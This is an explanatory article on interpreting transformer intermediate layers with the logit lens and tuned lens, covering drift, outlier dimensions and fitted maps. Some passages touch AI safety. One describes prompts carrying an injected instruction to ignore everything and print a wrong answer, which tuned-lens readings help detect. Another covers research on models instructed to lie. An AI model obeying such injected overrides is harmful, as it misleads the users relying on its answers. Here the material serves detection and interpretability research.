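# Reading predictions from the intermediate layers of transformers: representational drift, superposition, and telling hidden information from absent information

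## How does a transformer build a prediction, and how is it read midway?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. A transformer computes these probabilities through dozens of layers, which are blocks of computation with learned weights. Each layer produces long lists of numbers that anyone with access to the weights can inspect. Researchers study these numbers to learn at what depth a prediction takes shape, what else the network computes on the way, and whether it carries information that never reaches its output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work that used intermediate layers to recover facts a model had been told not to reveal.

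The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is to apply the model's last step, which turns internal activations into a prediction, to that layer's output. This method, called the logit lens, needs no training and only a few lines of code, but on some layers of some models it produces nonsensical predictions.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 50,257 tokens. At each position t in the sequence, the model predicts the token at position t+1 using only the tokens up to and including position t. It does this for all positions in parallel.

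At every position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream. In the largest GPT-2, with 1,558 million parameters, the vector has 1,600 entries. It starts out as an embedding, which is a learned vector for the token plus one for its position. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Write h_l for the state that enters layer l, meaning the value of the residual stream at that depth and position, and F_l for what the layer computes. The update is

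h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the state at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. The paper also reports hints that some components do this, which would free up room in the vector.

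F_l also depends on the states at earlier positions, although the notation doesn't show this. A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (the MLP). The MLP works on one position at a time, while the attention heads copy information from the residual streams of earlier positions into the current one. Information that matters for the prediction at position t can therefore be stored several tokens back until a head copies it to t.

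### From the last state to a probability

Number the layers from 0 to L−1, so that h_L is the last state. The model first normalises it. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread and applies a learned scale and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised state with a token's column is that token's logit, a raw score. Last comes the softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Altogether:

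p = softmax(Norm(h_L) W_U)

The last state is a sum, so each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes a token's logit as one term for the embedding plus one for each attention block and each MLP. Each term is the dot product of what that component wrote with the token's column. This is exact only if one treats the normalisation as a fixed scale, but it actually divides by a spread that depends on the whole state. Because a logit is a running total, an observer can read it before the last layer has contributed.

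### Deriving the logit lens

Applying the update rule over and over from layer l onwards gives the last state as the current one plus all later updates:

h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, obtain the logit lens by setting every term after h_l to zero:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

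A softmax turns the result into a distribution over the vocabulary, which is what the model would output if no later layer added anything. The formula has to keep the normalisation because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) notes, training fits W_U only to the output of that normalisation. But W_U is also trained only on final-layer states, and the lens applies it to earlier ones. The lens sets the later updates to zero for convenience, and the model never runs that way.

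### What GPT-2 showed in 2020

The name and the method come from *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020). The post runs the largest GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and decodes the state at every layer, from 0 to 47, at each position.

The readings made sense far more often than one might expect. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave better ones. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" for a while, then the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" and later a comma (the paper has "billion", so the model itself was wrong here). By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually already at or near the top of the list.

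nostalgebraist found one result odd. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to unembed them, so the lens applied to the raw embedding returns more or less the input token. One would expect the early layers to look like the input, the late layers like the output, with a gradual change between. Instead the input seemed to vanish after a single layer. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the measure behind this impression was not a true distance, and when nostalgebraist measured from the input's side the jump shrank a good deal. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, which is low but well above the bottom. So "discarded" was too strong.

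A few months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already fed BERT's intermediate states into its output layer. BERT learns to fill in masked words, so the right answer here is the input sentence itself. Most intermediate layers of most models reproduced over 80% of its tokens.

Later work has changed how the early layers are interpreted. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examined four models, including the same large GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, with the tuned lens, which applies a fitted map before the logit lens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens came from the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Across models, some 60 to 80% of these early top tokens were replaced by the final layer. The plain logit lens produced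 mostly rare tokens at the same depth. Rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary, so a failed decoding would look roughly like this. nostalgebraist had been puzzled that early layers gave "Garland" about as often as a sensible context-free continuation. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the sensible continuation was present but the logit lens failed to decode it. That depends on the fitted map not supplying the frequent tokens itself, a possibility they tested and rejected.

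### Why it works at all

Training does not require that applying W_U to an intermediate state produce a meaningful prediction. nostalgebraist describes a hypothetical network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the incoming vector in some arbitrary way. This network would lose no information and give the same outputs, but the logit lens would fail on it.

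Residual connections make such a network unlikely. They carry the old vector to the next layer unchanged, so to rotate it, a layer would have to use its update to subtract the old version and add the new one. Keeping the same coordinates requires no such update. All layers therefore read from and write to one vector space, which W_U reads at the end. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, probably helps too, since it penalizes many small changes less than one large change.

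Some direct evidence supports gradual refinement. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers and argued that each block in a residual network moves the state roughly in the direction that lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B and found that at every layer the update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time. When they replaced each of the 32 layers in turn with one that does nothing, only removing the first did serious damage. The alignment was weak, however, with a cosine similarity that never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far above chance in a space with millions of dimensions, but it means that at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient, so the rest could represent things other than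 the next token.

Residual connections alone are also not enough. Kao and colleagues found that BERT-large decoded much worse than BERT-base, especially in the earlier layers, although both have the same residual connections and normalisation. A shared vector space makes it easy for a model to keep a piece of information in the same place from layer to layer, but does not force it to.

### Features, maps and probes

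"The same place" can be defined as the same direction in the residual stream. Researchers usually assume that a model represents each feature, such as the text being in French or the next word being a city, as a direction. The strength of the feature is then the dot product of the state with a unit vector along that direction. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives this as the formal definition. Belrose and colleagues call it a hypothesis that they adopt for simplicity, which seems safer. On this view, each column of W_U is also a direction, and the logit lens measures all 50,257 of them at once in GPT-2, but none of these columns stands for "the text is in French".

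An affine map multiplies a vector h by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b, giving A h + b. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (times 1.8, plus 32) is a one-dimensional example. Affine maps can undo a rotation, a stretch or a shift between one layer's coordinates and another's.

A probe is a classifier trained on states to predict a chosen label. To find out whether layer 10 represents parts of speech, researchers run the model on labelled sentences, collect the states after layer 10, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. They can train a probe for any property they have labels for, including properties with no column in W_U.

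### Measuring how good a reading is

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model's final distribution p gives "Paris" 1/2, "Lyon" 1/4, and "Nice" and "Lille" 1/8 each. At some middle layer, the lens gives a distribution q in which "Paris" has 1/4, "Lyon" has 1/2, and the other two are unchanged.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a token | Its place when the tokens stand in order of probability | "Paris" has rank 2 at the middle layer and rank 1 at the end |
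| Top-k hit rate | Share of positions at which the target token is among the lens's k most probable | For "Paris", a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 2 |
| KL divergence from final to layer, in bits | Sum over tokens of p × log2(p/q); zero when the two agree | 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25 bits |
| Perplexity | 2 to the power of the average of −log2(probability of the token that actually comes next) | A lens that always gives the right token 1/4 has perplexity 4 |

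Perplexity compares the lens's predictions with the actual text, while KL divergence compares them with the model's own final output. The two measures can disagree where the model is wrong. Ranks and hit rates can use either target, so readers need to check which one a study uses. Gupta and colleagues track the token the model finally outputs and record the first layer at which it reaches rank 1. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reach rank 1 around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20.

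KL divergence is the measure that needs the most care. It is not symmetric, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to both the input and the output even when those two are far apart, as Gurkenglas pointed out. It also grows very large when the lens gives almost no probability to a token that the final layer favours. *Lngram* (2026), which adds a memory for short token sequences to a language model, reports that KL divergence from the final output falls faster with depth than in a comparable model without the memory, and concludes that information relevant to the prediction enters earlier. That may be right, but the same curve would appear if the information entered at the same depth in both models and the new one merely stored it in a form closer to what W_U reads.

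### When the lens shows nothing

One of nostalgebraist's prompts contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, stopping at the second "plasma". The repetition should make the second "plasma" easy to predict, and the model does predict it. Yet the logit lens places "plasma" far down its list of predictions until the last few layers.

The lens's output at this one position does not distinguish between four possibilities. The middle layers may already represent that "plasma" comes next, but along a direction that W_U does not map to "plasma". The direction may be the right one, but other features active in the same state obscure it. The information may also be at another position. The lens shows the first "plasma" unusually well preserved at its own position, deep into the network, so an attention head could fetch it from there at a late layer. Or no earlier layer may have computed the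 repetition, in which case the information is absent.

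## Why does the output matrix misread earlier layers?

A middle layer may represent that "plasma" comes next while W_U still gives "plasma" a low score. In some models, W_U misreads most layers this way. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues ran the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

The lens is no more accurate on newer models. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The lens's top token matched the model's final one about 1% of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3 to 10% in the middle layers, and 30 to 50% in the last fifth. A tuned lens, which applies one affine map per layer, found the final token at layer 1 in 20 to 33% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures is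 used. The paper attributes the gap to superposition, meaning that features share overlapping directions. But the affine maps close much of the gap, as they would if the early layers simply used different coordinates, so the measurement does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### An example with two tokens

Take a residual stream with two entries, a vocabulary of two tokens and no normalisation. The column of W_U for "cat" is (1, 0) and the column for "dog" is (0, 1), so the first entry of a state is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". The last state is (3, 0), and the model outputs "cat". An earlier layer can hold the same content in a form that W_U misreads:

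| State at the earlier layer | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Logit lens gives | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), same form as the last state | 3 | 0 | "cat" | None needed |
| (0, 3), turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 3 | "dog" | Turn it back |
| (3, 5), with an offset of (0, 5) added | 3 | 5 | "dog" | Subtract (0, 5) |

A single input isn't enough to identify the right repair. Rotating the offset state (3, 5) clockwise by 90 degrees gives (5, −3), which is read as "cat" again. But a "dog" state with the same offset is (0, 8), and the same rotation turns it into (8, 0), which is wrongly read as "cat" too.

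### Offsets and leftovers

Belrose and colleagues point out that leaving out the later layers' additions is neutral only if those additions average to zero, which training does not require. If the later layers write something close to (0, −5) on every input, the earlier layers can carry (0, 5) without making the prediction worse.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the logit lens for systematic errors by averaging its probability for each token over many positions, doing the same for the model's final output, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave the tokens the model outputs 16 to 32 times less probability than the last layer did, on a geometric average. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters,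 differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, a factor of about 1.005.

A bias this large is a problem for anyone who reads the layers as a sequence. If the lens underrates "the" at layer 10 on every input, its score for "the" will rise in later layers on every input, so the rise isn't evidence that the model has computed anything about the particular text. Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the early readings and win on average.

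A constant offset would produce such a bias, but so would some other changes. The lens can also be wrong when the bias is zero. Suppose a layer swaps the two axes of the example, so that "cat" states become (0, 3) and "dog" states become (3, 0). If the two are equally common, the lens's average prediction is exactly right even though it misreads every state.

On BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) conjectures that this happens because the residual connections keep passing on the embedding of token t, although the stream at that position has to end as a prediction of token t+1. If a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed, whatever remains of the embedding raises the input token's score. Subtracting a constant can't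 fix this, because what remains differs from token to token. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 also shares it and the lens almost never returned the input token there.

### Outlier dimensions and growing states

In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream vary far more than the others. These outlier dimensions, also known as rogue dimensions, affect the lens through the normalisation. If a state has 1,600 entries of typical size 1 and one of them is changed to 200, the spread rises from 1 to about 5.1, so the normalisation shrinks every other entry about fivefold. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 that depend on those other entries become 0.39, 0.20 and 0, and the probabilities flatten from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The outlier also shifts the scores directly, in favour of tokens with large entries in that dimension.

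Outliers at the last layer need not cause problems, because training fits W_U and the final normalisation to them. Earlier layers can have different outliers. In Pythia 12B, for example, two outlier dimensions first appear at layer 4. Belrose and colleagues warn that the lens's predictions may therefore be worse than the information in the state would allow.

State vectors also get longer with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine small 12-layer models of the GPT-2 type, each with 125 million parameters, and analysed the five that trained successfully. In these, the state grew by a factor of 1.74 over the last few layers. In the larger models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the updates to the state grew up to tenfold towards the end of the network.

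A difference in length between early and final states does no harm by itself, because the normalisation removes it. But this also hides how small an early component was. Suppose the first coordinate represents "cat" and the second "dog". If an early state is (1, 2) and the last layers add (9, 0), the final state is (10, 2), which clearly favours "cat". Rescaled to the length of the final state, the early state becomes about (4.6, 9.1), and the lens gives a confident "dog". The later layers didn't have to remove the "dog" component, because the "cat" component they added was much larger.

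### Measuring drift

Offsets, outliers and length explain only part of the misreading. Different layers may also represent the same feature differently, a possibility Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They looked for it in Pythia 12B by computing each layer's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of entries in the state varies together. They then compared the matrices of every two layers by cosine similarity, which ignores differences in overall size.

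When all dimensions are included, the two outliers dominate the comparison because variance grows with the square of the spread. A dimension with 100 times the usual spread has 10,000 times the usual variance. With the two outliers removed, similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers grows. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones just before it, which hurts the logit lens because W_U fits only the states after that jump. The less alike two layers were, the worse a map fitted at one tended to work at the other (rank correlation −0.78).

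Covariance is still indirect evidence. It changes when a feature starts or stops varying, even if no feature has changed direction, and it stays the same when two features of equal variance swap directions.

Later work follows individual features instead. The usual method subtracts the mean state of examples that lack a property from the mean state of examples that have it, and treats the difference as the property's direction at that layer. The cosine between the directions at two layers is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Noise also lowers the cosine, so the measurement needs a baseline. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 17 concepts in 29 models, estimated each direction twice at the same layer from separate halves of the data, and the two estimates had a cosine of 0.970. The cosines between the layer where a concept starts to take shape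 and the layer where it is complete were much lower. How low they were depends partly on the method, since the cosine tended to be lower when the method assigned more layers to a concept (a correlation of −0.53).

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports much the same for steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to a state to change the model's behaviour. In models 28 to 34 layers deep, directions for the same property were close to perpendicular at distant layers. One exception, labelled risk-persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. The paper also notes that two related directions turn together, so comparing them at any single layer shows their relationship. Averaging each direction over the layers before comparing them hides the relationship, because the vectors being averaged are nearly perpendicular.

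Oskin found that the whole set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary text without reference to the concepts, predicted the new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming they had not moved. The same rotation worked on other inputs. If successive turns were unrelated, a direction's cosine with its original would fall to about 0.5 after five layers and 0.26 after ten. It is unknown whether concept directions in large models turn this fast.

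### How a sum can turn

Layers only add to the stream, but they can still make it drift by copying a feature to a new direction and cancelling the original. Suppose a feature has strength s along the direction u. A layer computes s as the dot product of the state with u, then adds s times (v − u). This removes the component along u and puts an equal one along v. In the two-token example, the layer reads 3 from the second entry of (0, 3) and adds (3, −3), which gives (3, 0). If it copied the feature without cancelling the original, it would add only (3, 0), and the result would be (3, 3), a tie between "cat" and "dog".

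The case for a stable basis was that a layer has to write an update to turn the basis but not to keep it fixed. Oskin's analysis weakens this argument, because layers write updates anyway and can turn the basis as a by-product. We can approximate what a layer adds to the state h by A h, where A is a matrix. The next state is then (I + A) h, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. If A is symmetric, so that swapping its rows and columns leaves it the same, it only stretches or shrinks the state along fixed perpendicular axes. An asymmetric A generally turns those axes as well. For example, a layer that adds (−0.55y, 0.55x) to the state (x, y) turns every state by about 29 degrees. Two such layers turn "cat" by about 58 degrees, past the 45 degrees at which the reading switches to "dog".

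A layer's design doesn't make A symmetric, because the layer reads the stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. Any matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part produces the rotation. On Oskin's measure, the antisymmetric part's share was 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix, in which the two parts are about equally large. This suggests that drift is the default and that stability across layers would need an explanation. The coordinates also look arbitrary. Oskin aligned two models trained from different random starting points by their output directions and found that their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be.

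### Directions that W_U barely reads

Some directions in the residual stream move the logits more than others, and the singular value decomposition of W_U ranks directions by the size of this effect. A step along a direction with singular value 10 moves the logits ten times as far as an equal step along one with singular value 1. A feature stored along a direction with a small singular value hardly shows in the logit lens, even at the last layer.

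Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined this spectrum in three Llama 2 models. One singular value is far larger than the rest, and its direction mostly tracks token frequency. The others decline markedly only at the very end. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% of directions "dark" (256 of the 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model), and initially hypothesized that models might store long-range context there, where it would not interfere with predicting the next token.

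Cancedda's experiments traced the important dark content to the first token. Removing the dark part of the stream raised the model's loss considerably, but when Cancedda exchanged the dark parts of two different texts at the same position, the loss no longer rose sharply. The exchange alters every position except the first, whose state is the same for all texts, so the content that matters had to be there. At that position, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector. Attention heads have to distribute a fixed amount of attention whether or not anything is worth copying, and this vector attracts the surplus. In the last few layers, MLPs and attention heads erase it and write the prediction in its place.

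This is a clear example of a model writing a vector and later cancelling it. The vector is also a constant offset, since it is the same in every text. The example is not evidence that models keep predictions in dark directions. The weak directions just above the dark ones also seem to matter little for prediction. When Cancedda kept the dark 5% but removed the next-weakest quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

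Researchers can also miss information by looking only at the top few tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the best layer recovered almost every attribute tested, including the colours and number of objects that nobody had asked about. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly retained what could change the answer, such as noise in the image. But probes given more of the top logits also recovered the material and size of the object in question, which the prompt had not mentioned, and some information about the background. W_U had therefore preserved these attributes in the differences between the scores of tokens that the model was unlikely to output.

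Probably no direction is completely invisible to W_U either, because W_U usually has several times as many token columns as the residual stream has dimensions, so the columns normally span the whole space. Oskin makes the stronger claim that the middle layers compute in a subspace that the unembedding discards. This claim is based on applying the logit lens to the output of each attention block and MLP, then measuring the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. At 90 degrees, an output shifts the scores neither toward nor away from the final logits overall, but it can still raise the scores of other tokens. Oskin's own breakdown shows outputs doing this, with most of the effect cancelling out by the end.

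An experiment by Oskin suggests that this orientation is useful. Attention averages vectors from several positions. If those vectors favoured particular next tokens, averaging would mix the predictions of different positions. Turning the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each position kept its own vector instead of averaging, the ratio was 1.05.

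Oskin then trained models with a penalty that pushed the scores at every layer to point the same way as the final logits. The runs that succeeded predicted text nearly as well as ordinary ones, but their MLPs added very large contributions towards the answer and attention added almost equally large ones against it. The penalty could therefore make every layer readable by W_U, but it changed how the model worked. The models were small, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large one.

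### Translating or computing

A reader that corrects for drift should translate what the earlier layer already represents into coordinates that W_U can read, without doing any of the later layers' work. With the copying operation, translation can't be cleanly separated from that work. Suppose u is an old direction for "Paris comes next" and v is the one that W_U reads. Writing s times (v − u) is then a change of coordinates. But if u is instead the direction for "the text is about France", the same update recalls a fact in a prompt about capitals. A matrix fitted between the two layers can reproduce the update equally well in both cases.

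Oskin's 29-degree turn is nearly the same for all inputs, but *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that depends on the instructions. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. In each condition they computed the direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The two directions were nearly parallel when they first emerged, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the end. The same thing happened when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. When the model was wrong because it lacked the information to answer, true and false statements separated less well and there was no clear direction to follow.

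Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the honest runs with their averages from the lying runs. This shifted both the answer and the direction, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the lie and the change in direction have a common cause, but do not claim that the change in direction causes the lie.

This result could arise because the model computes a new feature, without any feature changing direction. Suppose one fixed direction represents whether the statement is true, with strength a, and another, perpendicular to it, represents which answer the model is about to give, with strength b. Honest answers agree with the truth and lies oppose it, so the measured directions are (a, b) in the honest condition and (a, −b) in the lying one. The cosine between them is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). It is 1 before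 the answer is decided (b = 0), falls to 0 when the two strengths are equal, and approaches −1 as b becomes much larger than a, which would match the reported pattern.

An affine map could not replace the later layers here. Suppose the middle layer represents the truth of the statement and the instruction along two separate directions and contains nothing else relevant. The output should be "True" for a true statement when the model is told to be honest and for a false statement when it is told to lie, and "False" in the other two cases. No weighted sum of the two features gives that pattern. An affine map's failure shows that the later layers compute something, but its success doesn't rule out computation, because the map may itself be computing, as the example of France and Paris shows.

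Oskin tested whether the last layers of the 12-layer models rotate an existing answer into place or write it afresh. Under the logit lens, the token the model finally predicted ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions only at the last layer. Over these last layers, the best-fitting rotation accounted for 38% of the change in the state, and 64% of the resulting state was content that the rotation could not supply. Oskin concludes that the model writes the answer afresh.

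"Afresh" is a stronger word than the measurement supports. A layer that turns (x, y) into (x, x + y) creates no information, since subtracting x recovers the old state. Yet if x and y are independent and have equal variance, the best-fitting rotation removes only 47% of the squared difference between the old and new states. Some of the 64% could therefore be copies of content already in the earlier layers. Oskin also notes that no reader applied to the final state can show how the answer got there, because the state is the same whether the layers rotated the answer into place or built it by addition.

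## How much does a fitted map recover, and how much does it supply itself?

An affine map can translate an early state into the coordinates that W_U uses, but it can also add predictions of its own. For example, a map that raises the score of "the" on every text will often agree with the model, whatever the state contains. Researchers fit these maps to match the model's predictions as closely as possible, and the match improves whether the information comes from the state or from the map. A map's agreement with the model is therefore informative only when compared with the agreement a map could reach using little or nothing of the state.

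### Fitting the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues derive the tuned lens by making two changes to the logit lens, which sets everything the later layers add to zero. The first change puts a constant vector b_l in place of that zero, which can cancel an offset shared by all states at layer l. The second multiplies the state by a matrix A_l, which can undo a rotation or a stretch:

TunedLens(h_l) = Norm(A_l h_l + b_l) W_U

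Fitting A_l and b_l starts with running the model on ordinary text and recording the state at layer l and the final distribution p at every position. The lens turns each state into a distribution q, and the loss is the KL divergence between p and q, averaged over positions. An optimiser changes A_l and b_l in small steps to lower the loss. The model, including W_U, stays fixed, and each layer gets its own map.

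Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. In the two-token example with the offset, the earlier state is (3, 5) and the last state is (3, 0). The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the untrained lens gives it 0.12, so the loss is 2.7 bits. Once b_l reaches (0, −5), the loss is zero.

Belrose and colleagues fitted the map to the model's own distribution, p, rather than to the token that actually comes next, so that training would not reward the map for learning more than the model had learned. After "model with 175", for example, the text continues with "billion", but GPT-2 predicts "million". A map fitted to the text would get a lower loss by predicting "billion", if anything in the state made that possible. With p as the target, predicting "billion" counts as an error.

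This choice restricts what the map predicts but not how it makes the prediction. If part of the model's output follows a simple pattern, such as the overall frequency of each word, the map can learn the pattern and apply it itself.

Reusing W_U keeps the maps fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 2.56 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity. They trained their own maps for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a full set took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Lombardo and colleagues trained for 500 steps on two L40S GPUs, which took up to about four days for the models with 32 billion parameters.

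### What the better scores show

On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. On the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, it did better whether or not the logit lens included the model's last layer, a workaround that nostalgebraist had tried on GPT-Neo. The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens.

A reader that ignored the text and always gave each token the model's average probability for it would also improve on both measures. Its bias would be zero, because bias compares the reader's average probabilities with the model's. Its perplexity would be far below 50,257, the perplexity of a uniform distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary, while a logit lens that gives high probability to the wrong tokens can have a perplexity above 50,257.

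Other results are harder to explain this way. Belrose and colleagues applied each of their Pythia 12B maps to the states of other layers and measured how much the loss rose, the "transfer penalty". A map that always gave the same answer would have no penalty. The penalties were small between neighbouring layers and larger between layers with less similar covariance, so the maps depend on the form of the states. Maps fitted at layers with the two outlier dimensions also did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

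The maps also transfer to closely related models. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted to Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

The readings also differ between texts in ways that can help detect manipulated prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's probability for each answer at every layer and passed these sequences to outlier detectors fitted only on normal prompts. On five of nine tasks, the detectors identified the manipulated prompts almost perfectly. Logit lens readings gave worse results on most tasks. A method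 that used the middle layer's states without a lens was better than the tuned lens on two tasks and worse on one.

In another experiment, they recorded the layer after which each lens's top answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, this layer tended to be later for questions whose answers the model had settled on late in training, and this held on all 11 tasks reported. The correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them. On one task, judging whether two questions are paraphrases, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

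Both experiments combine readings from all layers, so neither shows that the earliest readings contain anything specific to the text.

### Shortcuts and low-rank maps

*Jump to Conclusions* (Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at about the same time as the tuned lens, uses linear maps as shortcuts from one layer to a later one. The tuned lens always maps to the end of the network, and its loss counts only errors that change the output. A shortcut fitted to reproduce a later state would penalize equally large errors equally, even if one lies in a direction that contributes little to the logits through W_U. It should therefore preserve more information unrelated to the next token than the tuned lens does, and predict that token less well. Belrose and colleagues left a comparison of the two methods to future work.

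LoRA-Lens (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) simplifies the matrix A_l by writing it as I + C_l, where the correction C_l has a low rank r and so responds to only r directions of the state. According to Lombardo and colleagues, a rank of 3 to 6% of the residual stream's dimensions is enough to match the full tuned lens, although they also give the range as 3 to 10%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 such dimensions, a full correction has about 2.4 million entries, and a correction with a rank of 5% of the dimensions needs about a tenth as many.

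Information about the next token may also lie outside those few directions, because the identity still passes the whole state to W_U. At the last layer, for example, the logit lens is exact, so the best correction is zero, yet the state contains the full prediction.

### Training the model to be readable

Another approach is to change the model so that its layers need less translation. Early-exit methods such as CALM train a model to stop at a middle layer once an easy prediction has settled. Belrose and colleagues point out that this requires changing the training, so it can't be used to study a model that already exists.

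In the experiments on 12-layer models described earlier, penalizing every layer's scores made the layers readable but also changed how the model worked. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) constrains individual units instead. Each MLP unit combines two values between 0 and 1, a and b. Some units compute a × b, which is high when both features are present, and others compute a × (1 − b), which is high when only the first is present. Attention heads can use the same construction.

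Oskin adds the penalty v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5, to make each value v clearly 0 or 1. If v has mean μ, the average penalty is μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v. A unit that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the others has an average penalty of zero, but so does a unit that is always 0. When the penalty was too strong, training produced units that were always 0, so Oskin added a second term that requires each unit to vary. Afterwards, 78% of the values in the MLPs and 50% of those in attention were clearly 0 or 1 and depended on context. Oskin reports that the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

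Even this model needed a tuned lens in its middle layers. The constraint makes it easier to see what a unit responds to, but the unit can still write its output in any direction. About half of the MLP values matched a category of tokens.

Oskin also reports that when training ties an attention head's output directly to the vocabulary, the head writes the same thing in every context, because reproducing the overall token frequencies is an easy way to lower the loss. A tuned lens can lower its loss the same way through b_l.

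### A prediction at the first layer

Lombardo and colleagues make the strongest claim based on fitted maps, concluding that the information needed for the prediction is present from the earliest layers but hidden in superposition. At layer 1 of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models they studied, the tuned lens ranks the model's final prediction first at 20% of positions or more, while the logit lens almost never does.

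They then use the maps to locate this information. A singular value decomposition of C_l ranks the directions of the state by how strongly the correction acts on them. The top k directions form what they call the predictive readout subspace. To compare two neighbouring layers, they compute the principal angles between their subspaces and average the cosines:

RSS_l = (cos θ_1 + … + cos θ_k) / k

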